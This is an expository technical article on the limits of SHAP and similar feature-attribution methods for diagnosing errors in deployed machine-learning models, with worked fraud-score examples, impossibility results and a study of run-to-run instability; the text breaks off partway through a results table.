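# Limits of SHAP and similar feature-attribution methods for diagnosing model errors in real time

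## How SHAP explains a prediction and what diagnosing an error requires

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) explains individual predictions of a machine-learning model. It takes a prediction, such as the probability that a card payment is fraudulent, and divides it among the model's inputs, giving each a positive or negative number. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced the method. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley had proposed the rule for this division in 1951 as a way to share earnings among people who had worked together.

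A feature attribution is a set of numbers, one per input feature, each giving that feature's share of one model output. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, treat attribution as a narrow problem within explanation, which also includes examples, rules and counterfactuals. SHAP is post-hoc, meaning that an engineer computes it after training without changing the model. This matters because tree ensembles and neural networks perform too many operations for anyone to read a feature's role from their parameters (Chen, Covert and colleagues, *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, 2022).

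Engineers also use attributions to find out why a model gave a wrong answer. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) observed that people were already using such explanations to debug models for healthcare providers, with little guidance on whether this worked. An attribution describes which inputs moved a particular output, but the engineer wants to know what is broken, often while the system is still serving customers.

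### The Shapley value

Suppose a model f has d features, and let N be the set of all of them. A coalition S is a set of features that keep their actual values while the remaining features count as absent. A value function v gives each coalition a number, namely the output to expect from the model when only the features in S are known. The SHAP value of feature i is then

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

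The bracket is the change in expected output when feature i joins the coalition S. The fraction in front is the weight of that coalition. If we reveal the features one at a time, there are d! possible orders, and the weight is the share of them in which exactly the members of S come before i. With three features, the empty coalition has weight 1/3, each of the two single-feature coalitions has weight 1/6, and the coalition of both other features has weight 1/3. A SHAP value is therefore the average change in expected output when feature i is revealed, taken over all orders. The averaging is needed because, in a model with interactions, this change can depend on which features are already known.

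Four properties single out this rule, and no other rule has all four.

- Efficiency: the SHAP values add up to the difference between this output and the average output, with nothing left over. Lundberg and Lee call this local accuracy.
- Symmetry: two features that make the same difference to every coalition receive the same value.
- Linearity: if a model is the sum of two smaller models, each feature's SHAP value is the sum of its values in the two.
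- Null player: a feature that makes no difference to any coalition receives zero.

Chen and colleagues caution against reading these properties as guarantees about the model. The properties hold relative to v, which a person builds on top of the model by deciding what it means for a feature to be "absent".

### Filling in absent features

Most models cannot run with a feature missing, so an absent feature must take some value. These values usually come from a set of reference examples called the background data, often a sample of training rows. To find v(S), the software takes each background row, replaces the features in S with the actual values from the case being explained, and runs the model on the result. The average output is v(S). Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, use 100 background rows, a common number in SHAP's official tutorials. They also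 stress that changing the background changes v itself, and therefore the correct answer.

The procedure just described gives the marginal value function, which draws the absent features from the background data regardless of the known features' values. The conditional value function instead averages the model's output only over values of the absent features that are plausible given the known ones. For example, if a person's weight is known, it considers only body mass indexes that are plausible for that weight. Sarpong and Commey note that the two functions agree only when the features are independent.

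Marginal and conditional SHAP values can differ substantially even for a very simple model. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) considers a model that outputs its first feature and ignores a second, correlated feature. Suppose both features are binary, always equal, and have the value 1 in half of cases. For the input (1,1), the output is 0.5 above the average. Marginal SHAP values attribute all of that difference to the first feature, while conditional SHAP values attribute 0.25 to each, because knowing either feature is enough to determine the output.

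Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional function. Because conditional expectations are hard to compute, they approximated it by assuming independent features, which in effect produces the marginal function. Chen and colleagues consider marginal values useful for debugging because they show which of several correlated inputs the model uses, but computing them requires running the model on unrealistic hybrid rows. Researchers still disagree about which function to use, and the choice affects what one can infer from an attribution.

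### A fraud score, worked through

Take a bank whose fraud model has two binary features. Feature a is 1 when the payment comes from a device that the customer has not used before, and b is 1 when the delivery address differs from the billing address. The model's output is

f = 0.1 + 0.5a + 0.3ab

so a new device raises the score by 0.5, and an unfamiliar address raises it by a further 0.3, but only in combination with a new device. In the background data a and b are independent and each is 1 half the time. (The marginal and conditional functions therefore agree.) A payment arrives with a = 1 and b = 1. The model returns 0.9, and the bank blocks the payment.

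With two features there are four coalitions.

| Known features | Expected output |
|---|---|
| none | 0.425 |
| a = 1 | 0.75 |
| b = 1 | 0.5 |
| a = 1 and b = 1 | 0.9 |

The second row, for example, comes from fixing a at 1 and letting b vary. Half the background rows then give 0.6 and half give 0.9, for an average of 0.75. If a is added first, the expected output rises from 0.425 to 0.75, a change of 0.325. If a is added after b, the output rises from 0.5 to 0.9, a change of 0.4. The SHAP value of a is the average of these two changes, 0.3625. For b, the two changes are 0.075 and 0.15, so its SHAP value is 0.1125. The two SHAP values add up to 0.475, the difference between the average output of 0.425 and this payment's output of 0.9.

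The SHAP values also depend on the background data, even when the model and the payment stay the same. If the bank compares the payment only with ordinary ones, those with a = 0 and b = 0, the starting point drops to 0.1 and the SHAP values become 0.65 and 0.15. Both pairs of values are correct. The first pair explains why this payment scored higher than the average payment, and the second explains why it scored higher than a payment from a familiar device to the home address. A reader who sees the values without the background data cannot tell which comparison they explain.

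Research on debugging also covers several attribution methods other than SHAP. LIME runs the model on many altered copies of the input, fits a simple linear model to the results with most weight on the closest copies, and uses the coefficients as attributions. Integrated Gradients moves in small steps from a reference input to the actual one, averages the slope of the output with respect to each feature along the way, and multiplies that average by the feature's total change. Feature ablation, or occlusion, replaces one feature at a time with a reference value and records how much the output changes. Ablating the fraud payment with zeros gives 0.8 for a and 0.3 for b. These add up to more than the entire score because the joint term is counted twice, which the Shapley average avoids.

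### From a wrong prediction to its cause

Suppose the customer now rings the bank and explains that she had bought a new phone and was sending her sister a present. The payment was legitimate, so the score of 0.9 and the decision to block it were wrong.

In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004) define a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. They count repair as part of removing faults, and note that a fault may lie dormant until circumstances cause it to produce an error. In machine learning, "error" usually means a prediction that disagrees with the true outcome, or label. The fault is the defect that produced the error, and diagnosis means finding that defect.

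Shankar and Parameswaran (2022), in *Towards Observability for Production Machine Learning Pipelines*, divide the work on a deployed system into three tasks: finding out how the system is doing now (detection), which components have errors (diagnosis), and which fixes would help (reaction). Each task can fail separately. A team may know that accuracy has dropped but have no idea where to look, or it may have found several broken components but not know which to fix first.

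Even detecting errors is hard, because labels arrive late or never. In an example from Shankar and Parameswaran, a system makes three predictions over six time steps. Its accuracy is unknown for the first two steps, 100 percent for the next three, and 67 percent at the sixth, when the last label arrives. Teams therefore monitor proxies for performance. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a literature review, lists shifts in the input data and in the distribution of labels as the usual ones, but Shankar and Parameswaran report that alarms on such shifts go off too often when nothing is wrong. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) presents a more refined detector that tracks disagreement statistics between models and, under certain assumptions about the shift, provably detects deterioration from unlabelled data. A correct alarm from such a detector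 can still leave the cause of the deterioration unknown.

Adebayo and colleagues sort the possible causes of an error by whether they enter through the training data, the model or its code, or the input at prediction time. A deployed system adds at least three more: the upstream pipeline (the jobs and tables that produce the features), a changed environment, and a wrong label. Any of the six could explain the blocked payment.

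| Kind of fault | How the payment came to count as an error | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Analysts had marked a batch of honest new-device payments as fraud, and the model learned from them | Correct the labels and retrain |
| Model or code | A release script loaded an outdated version of the model | Deploy the right version |
| Corrupted input at prediction time | The shop's website garbled the device identifier in this one request | Validate the input |
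| Upstream pipeline | The nightly update of the table of familiar devices failed, so old devices look new | Mend and rerun the job |
| Changed environment | A popular phone has just gone on sale, and many honest customers are switching | Retrain or recalibrate on recent data |
| Wrong label | The call came from the thief, and the bank recorded a fraudulent payment as legitimate | Correct the record and leave the model alone |

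In every row, the model receives a = 1 and b = 1 and returns 0.9. With the same background data, the SHAP values are also the same in every row, 0.3625 and 0.1125, because the formula uses the model, the input and the background, but not the true outcome. It is also possible that nothing is broken. If the model's scores are well calibrated, one in ten payments with a score of 0.9 is legitimate, and this customer's payment may be one of them.

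The attribution is still somewhat useful because an engineer who sees the large share for a would check the device feature first. The problem involves devices in four of the six rows, although a different table could easily be written in which it did not. To tell those four apart, the engineer also needs the log of last night's job, the history of the training labels, and the outcomes of other customers' payments.

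Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, give an experimental example of two causes that look alike in the data. Their model predicts which subscribers will leave a music streaming service. In one scenario, they drew more low-activity users into the sample, so users really were less active. In another, they imitated a failed join between two tables by setting recorded activity to zero in a random half of the rows, although those users were listening as much as before. Recorded activity falls in both scenarios, but only genuinely inactive users are more likely to leave.

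They then estimated the model's current F1-score, a measure of classification quality between 0 and 1, with two techniques that need no new labels. Importance weighting assumes that the population has changed. Its estimate was off by 0.01 when the population's behaviour had changed and by 0.16 when the join had failed. Optimal transport, used in a way that assumes only the recording has changed, was off by 0.05 when the join had failed and by 0.41 when the population's behaviour had changed. These faults were simulated in one dataset, so the exact figures deserve little weight. But an engineer who guessed the wrong cause would misjudge the model's performance, and might also retrain the model when a table needed repair.

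"Changed environment" can also refer to more than one kind of change. Shankar and Parameswaran give the example of a model that predicts whether a taxi passenger will tip well. In a recession, passengers tip less for the same kind of ride, so the relation between features and outcome changes (concept shift). On New Year's Eve, there are more rides near Times Square, but the relation between a ride and its tip stays the same (covariate shift).

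*Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (2024) uses a finer classification, a taxonomy of 92 fault types by Humbatova and colleagues, drawn from 1,059 online posts and code-repository issues and from interviews with 20 developers. Some causes have little to do with machine learning. A 2021 conference talk on machine learning in production, whose slides USENIX published, lists badly validated releases, overloaded servers and unexpected interactions between systems as the usual problems. None of these is an input feature, so a feature attribution cannot include them.

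### Three meanings of "real time"

How much of this work is possible depends on how soon someone needs the answer, and "real time" can mean at least three different deadlines.

The tightest deadline is within the request. The bank has to approve or block the payment while the customer waits, so an explanation can influence the decision only if it is ready by then. Whether SHAP values can be ready in time depends on the estimator, the procedure that computes or approximates them, because an exact calculation for one of d features runs through 2^(d−1) coalitions. Even with a fast estimator, nobody can diagnose an error at this point, because the label does not exist yet and nobody knows whether the prediction is wrong. A program can at most flag the prediction as suspicious.

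When an alert fires, an on-call engineer has minutes to hours to decide whether to switch to a fallback, roll back a release or warn the teams that rely on the predictions. She can compare thousands of recent predictions with yesterday's and check job logs and release histories, but she usually has few labels. Leest and colleagues note that in fraud detection, confirmation may have to wait for a manual investigation, a customer's report or a chargeback (the reversal of a payment through the card company). At this stage, the engineer needs an attribution to help her choose which component to inspect first.

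Later review happens days to months afterwards, when many of the labels have arrived. The team can then group the errors, look for what they have in common, and use loss attribution, which divides the size of the error, rather than the prediction, among the features. Some faults are found only this late. In *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024), an interview study of machine-learning engineers, one participant described a feature that had half of its values missing for a "long time", and another had found a bug that they thought only someone "curiously reading the code" would have noticed.

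## What mathematics allows one to infer from an attribution

Because the true outcome does not enter the calculation, two payments with identical features receive identical SHAP values even when one is fraudulent and the other honest. (Loss attribution differs here, because it puts the label into the value function.)

The blocked payment's SHAP values, 0.3625 for the new device and 0.1125 for the unfamiliar address, are compatible with three different errors. The shop's website may have garbled the device identifier. The correct input would then be a = 0 and b = 1, for which the model returns 0.1 and the SHAP values are −0.3625 and 0.0375. The model may instead have learned from mislabelled payments. If correct labels would have produced the model 0.1 + 0.1a + 0.3ab, for example, the payment would score 0.5, with SHAP values of 0.1625 and 0.1125. Or the only mistake may be in the recorded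 label, in which case the model and input are correct, and so are the original SHAP values.

The engineer could tell these cases apart by comparing the values she sees with those for the correct input or the correct model, but she will have neither until she finds the fault.

Attributions can still correlate with errors. A team with a year of labelled payments may notice that scores driven almost entirely by the device feature are often wrong, and flag such scores in future. This can work, but the knowledge about errors comes from the old labels. Once the model and the background are fixed, the input determines the SHAP values, so they cannot contain more information about the outcome than the input does, though they may present it in a more convenient form.

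The choice of background data can also hide a fault. Suppose the nightly update of the table of familiar devices fails, so that every device now looks new, and the monitoring software draws its background from the same day's payments. Every background row then has a = 1. The average output rises to 0.75, the SHAP value of the device feature falls to 0 even though that feature is the broken one, and the remaining 0.15 goes to the address. The calculation is correct, because the device feature no longer distinguishes this payment from the others.

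SHAP values give the difference between a model's output for a particular input and its average output over the background data, divided among the features in one particular way. One can infer more if the model is additive, meaning that it is a sum of terms that each involve a single feature, but most models that people want explained are not. In an additive model, the marginal SHAP value of a feature is its own term minus that term's average, so an engineer can recover the whole term, up to a constant, by computing SHAP values at many inputs.

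### From the attribution to the model's behaviour

Debugging usually requires inferring what the model would do with a different input, such as whether the score would fall if the device were familiar, or whether the model responds to a feature at all. An attribution can seem to answer these questions. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of clinical trials whose researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of patient survival.

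Models that respond differently to a feature can have the same SHAP value for it. Suppose a model has one feature, x, the background consists of the values 0 and 2, and the input is 1. With only one feature, the SHAP value is the output minus the average output over the background. For f(x) = x, this is 1 − 1 = 0, even though the output changes one for one with x. The SHAP value is also zero for the constant model f(x) = 1 and for f(x) = 2 − x, whose output falls as x rises.

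The attribution can also change while the model's behaviour near the input stays the same. If f(x) = x up to 1.5 and f then runs in a straight line to some value c at x = 2, the average over the background is c/2, so the SHAP value at the input 1 is 1 − c/2. This is 1 when c = 0 and −1 when c = 4, and a suitable choice of c gives any other value.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this freedom exists quite generally. Their theorem covers every attribution method with two properties:

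- Completeness, another name for efficiency: the attributions add up to the output minus the average output.
- Linearity, in a narrow sense: if the model is a sum of one-feature terms, each feature receives the attribution that its term would receive on its own.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

They treat the engineer's question as a hypothesis test. Say she wants to know whether the output rises or falls as feature j increases, within a distance δ of the input. She may use any rule she likes, including a randomised one, as long as it takes only the attribution as its input. The rule's specificity is the probability that it correctly answers "rises", taken for the rising model on which it does worst. Its sensitivity is the probability that it correctly answers "falls", again for the worst falling model. An engineer who ignores the attribution and tosses a coin gets 0.5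 for both, and one who always answers "falls" gets 0 and 1. The theorem is that no rule can do better than this kind of guessing:

$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

The theorem needs two assumptions. First, the feature can vary around the input, and some of the background data lies nearby but outside the distance δ. Second, the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest near the input with linear pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size with the common ReLU activation satisfy the second assumption because they can represent any piecewise linear function.

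The proof works like the example with the adjustable value c. For any behaviour near the input and any number, some model has that behaviour and that number as its attribution. So for every model whose output rises with the feature near the input, there is another whose output falls but which has the same attribution for the feature. This also holds when there are many features, because one of the possible models depends on feature j alone, and completeness and linearity then fix that feature's attribution at the output minus the average.

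The same argument applies to whether the model responds to a feature at all, which an engineer must determine to identify a spurious feature. If the changes of interest are small enough, the simple gradient (the slope of the output at the input) shows whether any differentiable model responds to the feature. SHAP values remain unreliable however small the changes are, because they depend on the model's output at background rows that may be far from the input.

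### Worst cases and typical models

The theorem is about the worst case. It shows that a rule can't be guaranteed to work, but the rule might still work on most of the models that people actually train.

Bilodeau and colleagues first address this with an easier task, in which the rule only needs to work on average. They consider models of the form axⁿ − x, draw a from a standard normal distribution, and explain the output at x = 1. If the background average of xⁿ is between 0.5 and 1, the attribution and the slope have opposite signs for 25 to 50 percent of the models.

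For example, when n = 2 and the background has mean 0 and mean square 0.75, the slope at the input is 2a − 1 and the SHAP value is 0.25a − 1. For every a between 0.5 and 4, the output rises with x at the input but the SHAP value is negative, and about 31 percent of draws fall in that range. Because the SHAP value is negative for practically every model in this family, its sign contains almost no information about the slope.

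They also ran experiments on eight datasets. Five were tables (wine origin, credit approval, chess outcomes, protein location in *E. coli* and the age of abalone) and three were image collections (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10). They trained ten neural networks on each dataset from different random seeds, and the classifiers' average accuracy ranged from 80 to 100 percent. The two tasks were to judge whether raising a feature increased the output more than lowering it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. For 20 test examples per dataset, they found the right answers by running the network on 20 copies of the example with that feature changed by up to 10 percent of its range in either direction. They computed SHAP for the tables with 100 background samples and 500 sampled coalitions, and tried 40 cut-off values for turning an attribution into an answer.

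SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all cases. Gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) did much better than chance on some tables and failed on others. On images, every method was close to chance. Widening the range of the changes to 50 percent or narrowing it to 1 percent gave similar results.

These experiments suggest that the theorem matters in practice, but they have limits. The image tests count each pixel as a feature, but the SHAP software estimated pixel attributions by blocking out groups of pixels, so the method was poorly suited to the question. All the models were neural networks, whereas people often use SHAP with tree ensembles. Bilodeau and colleagues also point out that a question about changes of 10 percent suits local methods. An engineer who suspects that a whole column has been replaced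 by zeros is asking about a much larger change.

How much one can infer also depends on what one already knows about the model. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) take all the models in a class that give the observed output at the input, then keep only those that also have the observed explanation. They call the explanation informative if the remaining set is less complex, meaning that its best model fits random labels less well. SHAP values are uninformative for the class of all decision trees but informative for shallow trees. Gradients are uninformative for the class of all differentiable functions, so SHAP is not the only method with this limitation.

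"Informative" is a weak standard here, since any strict reduction in complexity meets it. Still, the result suggests checking the model's structure before relying on an attribution. Boosting with single-split trees produces an additive model, whose SHAP values support strong conclusions, but there is no such assurance for a model made of several hundred deep trees.

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. The usual interpretations of SHAP values require a model that is either stable, meaning its output changes little between similar inputs, or additive. If SHAP values are stable in a neighbourhood of the input, they are informative in the sense of Günther and colleagues. The paper recommends looking at the SHAP values of many inputs together, because those of a single input do not represent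 how the model works. Even a plot of many inputs can mislead if the model is not additive.

The alternative that Bilodeau and colleagues propose is to state the question exactly and then run the model. To find out whether a model responds to a feature within a distance δ, one draws n random values of the feature, runs the model on each, and looks for a change. This never raises a false alarm. If the output changes by at most L per unit of the feature, the probability of detecting a response of size ε is, in the worst case,

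$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^{n}$$

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five runs detect the response 92 percent of the time. When several features may change together, the number of runs needed grows exponentially. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that ten features require roughly 20,000 runs for a detection rate above 90 percent.

In the fraud example, a single run is enough. Setting a to 0 and leaving b at 1 gives a score of 0.1, so the payment would have scored 0.8 lower from a familiar device. The engineer could not have worked out that figure from the SHAP value of 0.3625. The run shows exactly how the model responds to this change, but like the attribution, it doesn't use the label, so she still has to find out whether the device was really new.

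### Important features with a score of zero

Since 2023, Xuanxiang Huang, Joao Marques-Silva and their co-authors have published another kind of counterexample, in which one feature determines the model's output but has a SHAP value of zero, while features that make no difference to the output have non-zero values. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) reviews this work. Its smallest example has two binary features. If x₁ = 1, the output is 1 whatever x₂ is. If x₁ = 0, the output is −0.5 when x₂ = 0 and 1.5 when x₂ = 1. All four inputs are equally likely, and the input to explain is (1,1).

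The average output is 0.75. Knowing only that x₁ = 1 raises the expected output to 1, and knowing only that x₂ = 1 raises it to 1.25. Revealing x₁ first therefore adds 0.25, while revealing it after x₂ subtracts 0.25, from 1.25 to 1. The SHAP value of x₁ is the average of these two changes, which is zero. Revealing x₂ first adds 0.5 and revealing it after x₁ adds 0, so its SHAP value is 0.25.

Suppose one of the two inputs might be corrupted. If the true value of x₂ was 0, the corruption did not affect the output, which would have been 1 anyway, but if the true value of x₁ was 0, the corruption changed the output from 1.5 to 1. An engineer who inspects the feature with the larger SHAP value will wrongly inspect x₂.

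Later versions of the argument address the objection that real models do not jump between a few values. Létoffé and colleagues give a model with two real-valued inputs in which the first feature again has a SHAP value of 0 and the second has 0.5. They then give a version with the same SHAP values that is Lipschitz-continuous, meaning that the rate at which its output can change is limited. They also report that the problem can arise in models that are differentiable any number of times.

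The null player property does not exclude any of this, because a feature may also receive zero when its effects on different coalitions cancel.

One reply to this criticism is that it depends on a particular definition of "relevant". Létoffé and colleagues call a set of features sufficient if fixing them at their actual values guarantees the output, and they call a feature relevant if it belongs to some minimal sufficient set. They call SHAP values "misleading" unless the values are zero for every irrelevant feature and nonzero for every relevant one. But Shapley's rule divides the difference between an output and the average output among the features, and in the example x₂ = 1 is associated with higher outputs over the whole set of inputs. One can regard the SHAP values as correct for dividing that difference but useless for identifying which features guarantee an output.

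In the fraud model, whether a feature is relevant depends on how "the output" is defined. Suppose the bank blocks anything that scores above 0.5. A new device alone gives a score of at least 0.6, which guarantees the block, so the unfamiliar address is irrelevant to the decision. The address still has a SHAP value of 0.1125, and few people would call this misleading, since the address raised the score from 0.6 to 0.9. If "the output" means the exact score instead of the decision, the address becomes relevant. For models with continuous outputs, someone has to choose how large a difference counts, and Létoffé and colleagues choose a tolerance below 0.25 for theirs. Sufficiency also has to hold for every possible combination of the other features, including combinations that never occur.

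Létoffé and colleagues propose keeping Shapley's formula but changing the value function, so that a coalition is worth 1 if it is sufficient and 0 otherwise. In the two-feature example, x₁ then receives 1 and x₂ receives 0. They compared the resulting rankings with those of the SHAP software on ten tabular datasets and MNIST, using a measure of overlap between 0 and 1 that emphasises the top few features. The average overlap ranged from 0 on MNIST to 0.84 on the iris flower dataset. They conclude that there is essentially no correlation, which seems inconsistent with the result for iris. The comparison shows that the two definitions often disagree, but it does not test which one helps to find a fault.

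### Interactions that average out

Cancellation is one instance of something more general. A feature's SHAP value is an average over coalitions, and very different sets of changes can have the same average. Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues (2021), in *Shapley Residuals*, compare two models:

f₁ = x₁ + x₂ + x₃

f₂ = x₁ + 2x₂x₃

The features are independent with mean zero. At the input (1,1,1), the models f₁ and f₂ both return 3, and each of the three features has a SHAP value of 1 in both models. If a fault resets x₂ to zero, however, f₁ falls to 2 and f₂ falls to 1.

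Their example of an admissions model is more troubling. The model scores applicants with the formula g + d − 2dg, where g is gender and d is department, each coded as 1 or −1, and admits anyone who scores above zero. An applicant with g = 1 and d = 1 scores 0 and is rejected. Both of her SHAP values are also zero. Changing only her gender would raise the score to 2 and get her admitted, but someone checking the attribution for discrimination would find no sign of it.

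The same thing happens with real data. Kumar and colleagues trained a small decision tree to predict whether an office was occupied from the light level and the hour of the day. Its area under the ROC curve on test data was 0.991, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. For a light level of 320 at ten o'clock, the tree gave a probability of 0.01, compared with an average of 0.24. Revealing the light level first raises the expected probability by 0.16, but revealing it after the hour lowers the probability by 0.24. These two effects average only −0.04, so ranking the features by the size of their SHAP values would place light far below the hour, which has a value of −0.19.

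A Shapley residual measures the information lost when SHAP averages a feature's changes across all coalitions. Kumar and colleagues find the closest approximation to those changes in which the feature acts independently, and the residual is the difference between the two. It is zero when the feature makes the same change to every coalition, and a large residual indicates that the SHAP value hides an interaction. The calculation covers every coalition, which limits it to about 20 or 30 features. Kumar and colleagues also note that nobody had yet studied whether people make better decisions with residuals. A large residual is not in itself evidence of a fault, since a correct model may need the interaction.

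### Features that only remove noise

Engineers often go beyond inferences about the model and conclude that a feature with a large attribution must be related to the outcome. If they know it is unrelated, they conclude that the model has gone wrong. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) shows that this reasoning fails even for very simple models.

Suppose the outcome is y = z, and a model has two inputs, x₁ = z + n and x₂ = n, where the noise n is independent of z. The best model is x₁ − x₂, which removes the noise and predicts the outcome perfectly. On its own, x₂ contains no information about y. A feature like x₂, which improves the prediction only by removing noise from another feature, is called a suppressor variable.

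When z = 1 and n = 3, the inputs are x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 3, and the output is 1. If both inputs have mean zero, their marginal SHAP values are 4 and −3. An engineer who knows that x₂ is unrelated to the outcome might mistake its large attribution for a sign of a spurious correlation and delete the feature. If z and n are normally distributed with equal variance, the best model without x₂ is x₁/2, and the mean squared error rises from zero to half the variance of the outcome.

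Haufe and colleagues give the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure depends on age, a good model needs age to adjust for it. They make the same point about protected attributes. A large attribution for sex in a hiring model may mean that the model favours one sex, or that it uses sex to remove an irrelevant difference from another feature. The attribution alone does not show which. The common test of removing the feature to see whether accuracy drops does not show it either, because removing a suppressor also lowers accuracy.

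The formula x₁ − x₂ contains x₂, so the SHAP value of x₂ is valid as a description of the formula. To draw a conclusion about the data, the engineer also has to know how the features and the outcome came about.

Suppose the feed for x₂ in this example fails and the system fills in the average value, zero. The inputs are now 4 and 0, and the model returns 4 instead of 1. The marginal SHAP values are 4 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, so the broken feature gets none of the attribution.

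### Which value function exposes which fault

The last result depends on the marginal value function. The conditional one gives 3 for x₁ and 1 for x₂ (again with normal variables of equal variance), because x₁ = 4 is a stronger sign of a high outcome when x₂ = 0 than it is alone. So the old dispute over how to treat absent features matters in practice, and the right answer may differ from one fault to another.

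*Error Analysis of Shapley Value-Based Model Explanations* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes the two sides as wanting attributions that are "true to the model" or "true to the data", a distinction it takes from earlier work by Chen and others. Marginal values are true to the model's formula, and conditional values to the information that features carry about the output. Bilodeau and colleagues report that Janzing and co-authors showed that conditional values can be large for a feature the model ignores, and that Sundararajan and Najmi brought the various Shapley methods into one framework and gave a case in which SHAP and Integrated Gradients disagree and neither is clearly right.

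When an engineer wants to know which column a model reads, marginal values are the better guide. Zhao and colleagues consider two features that record the same quantity in different units, with x₁ = 2x₂. The models 10x₁ + x₂ and x₁ + 19x₂ always agree on such data. For the input (2,1), both return 21, but the marginal SHAP values are 20 and 1 for one model and 2 and 19 for the other. If the feed for x₁ drops to zero, the outputs fall to 1 and 19, exactly as these values would suggest. The conditional values are 10.5 for each feature in both models, so they give no hint of which model is more exposed. Zhao and colleagues regard the unequal marginal values as a defect, because the features carry the same information. That is reasonable for scientific discovery, but someone responsible for the feeds needs to know about the difference. (Retraining may replace one model with the other, and *The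 Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a separate limit on rankings of such collinear features.)

Conditional SHAP values are more useful than marginal ones when the relations between features have changed. Kumar and colleagues consider the model x₁ + 3x₂ at the input (1,1), where the features have mean zero, variance 1 and correlation α. The conditional values are 1 + α and 3 − α. If the correlation rises from 0 to 0.9 and the team updates its background data, these values move from 1 and 3 to 1.9 and 2.1, although the model and the input are the same. The marginal values stay at 1 and 3. Neither kind of value reflects a change in how the outcome depends on the features until someone retrains the model.

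| Situation | Marginal SHAP values (x₁, x₂) | Conditional SHAP values (x₁, x₂) |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate columns, model 10x₁ + x₂ | 20, 1 | 10.5, 10.5 |
| Suppressor in working order | 4, −3 | 1.5, −0.5 |
| Suppressor feed stuck at zero | 4, 0 | 3, 1 |
| Correlation rises to 0.9, model x₁ + 3x₂ | 1, 3 (unchanged) | 1.9, 2.1 (previously 1, 3) |

The conditional values in the table are exact because the distributions are known. In practice, the software must estimate these values from data, which is hardest for unusual inputs. Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with the model 10x₂, which ignores x₁, and two independent features. Among 100 background rows, only the row being explained has x₁ = 5, and its x₂ is 1. A simple estimate of the expected output given x₁ = 5 uses only that row and gives 10 instead of the correct 0. As a result, x₁ receives about 5 of the 10 points when it should receive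 none. Smoothing the data reduces this error but introduces others, and Zhao and colleagues found no clear rule for how much to smooth. Corrupted inputs are often outliers of this kind, so the estimate is likely to be worst for the inputs an engineer most needs to diagnose.

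## How much attributions change between repeated runs

The SHAP values for the blocked payment were exact because its model has two features and a simple background. Real models have more features, so the software usually estimates the values by random sampling, and two runs on the same prediction can give different explanations. When an engineer compares attributions from before and after a fault began, any difference may come from the fault or only from the random sampling.

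Even when the input stays the same, its attribution can change for four reasons:

- Sampling inside the estimator. Kernel SHAP, a common estimator that works with any model, fits the SHAP values to the model's average outputs for many coalitions. When there are too many coalitions to run, it tries a random selection.
- The background data. A new random draw of background rows gives a slightly different value function.
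- Retraining. A new random seed can produce a model that is about as accurate but relies on different features.
- The attribution method. LIME, feature ablation and the various kinds of Shapley value divide the output by different rules.

Changing only the background sample can noticeably change SHAP values. Suppose the bank draws 100 background payments and 56 of them, rather than 50, come from new devices. Half of the payments from new devices and half of the rest go to an unfamiliar address. The SHAP value of the device feature then falls from 0.3625 to 0.319, and that of the address feature rises from 0.1125 to 0.117. Roughly one draw in four is at least this uneven. The device feature still has a much larger value here, but a change of this size could reverse the order of two features with nearly equal SHAP values.

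### Five runs on the same prediction

Hwang and colleagues measured how often such reversals happen. They used four public datasets: German Credit and Give Me Some Credit (loan risk), Diabetes (medical measurements) and ACS Income (census records from Virginia). On each they trained five types of model, namely a decision tree, a random forest, the boosted trees of XGBoost, a plain neural network and an FT-Transformer, which adapts the transformer architecture to tables. They then kept each trained model fixed and explained every test row five times, with 100 newly drawn background rows in each run. (For one model on Give Me Some Credit, a single run over the 9,000 test rows took about 24 hours.)

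Five runs give ten pairs of SHAP results for each prediction. For each pair, the researchers calculated the numerical distance between the two sets of values, the overlap between the top three features by absolute value, and rank-biased overlap, which compares the full rankings but gives most weight to the top. They judged the size of these differences against random baselines. For the rankings, they made two slightly shuffled copies of one feature order and used the average distance between the copies. For the numerical distance, they randomly divided a total of 0.4 among the features twice and calculated the typical distance between the two results.

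Replacing one feature among the top three is enough to exceed the ranking baseline, so the top-three rates are the share of pairs of runs in which the two sets differ. The numerical baseline is very lenient. For ten features, the paper's formula puts it at 0.125 or more, while on Give Me Some Credit the SHAP values from a random background differed by an average of 0.006 to 0.010 from those computed with all training rows. Almost no pair of runs exceeded the numerical baseline on any dataset, but this is weak evidence that the explanations agreed.

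The rankings were much less stable. These are the results for the FT-Transformer with random backgrounds:

| Dataset | Rows | Features | Pairs of runs with a different top three | Pairs of runs with a different leading feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 988 | 16 | 28% | 4.4% |
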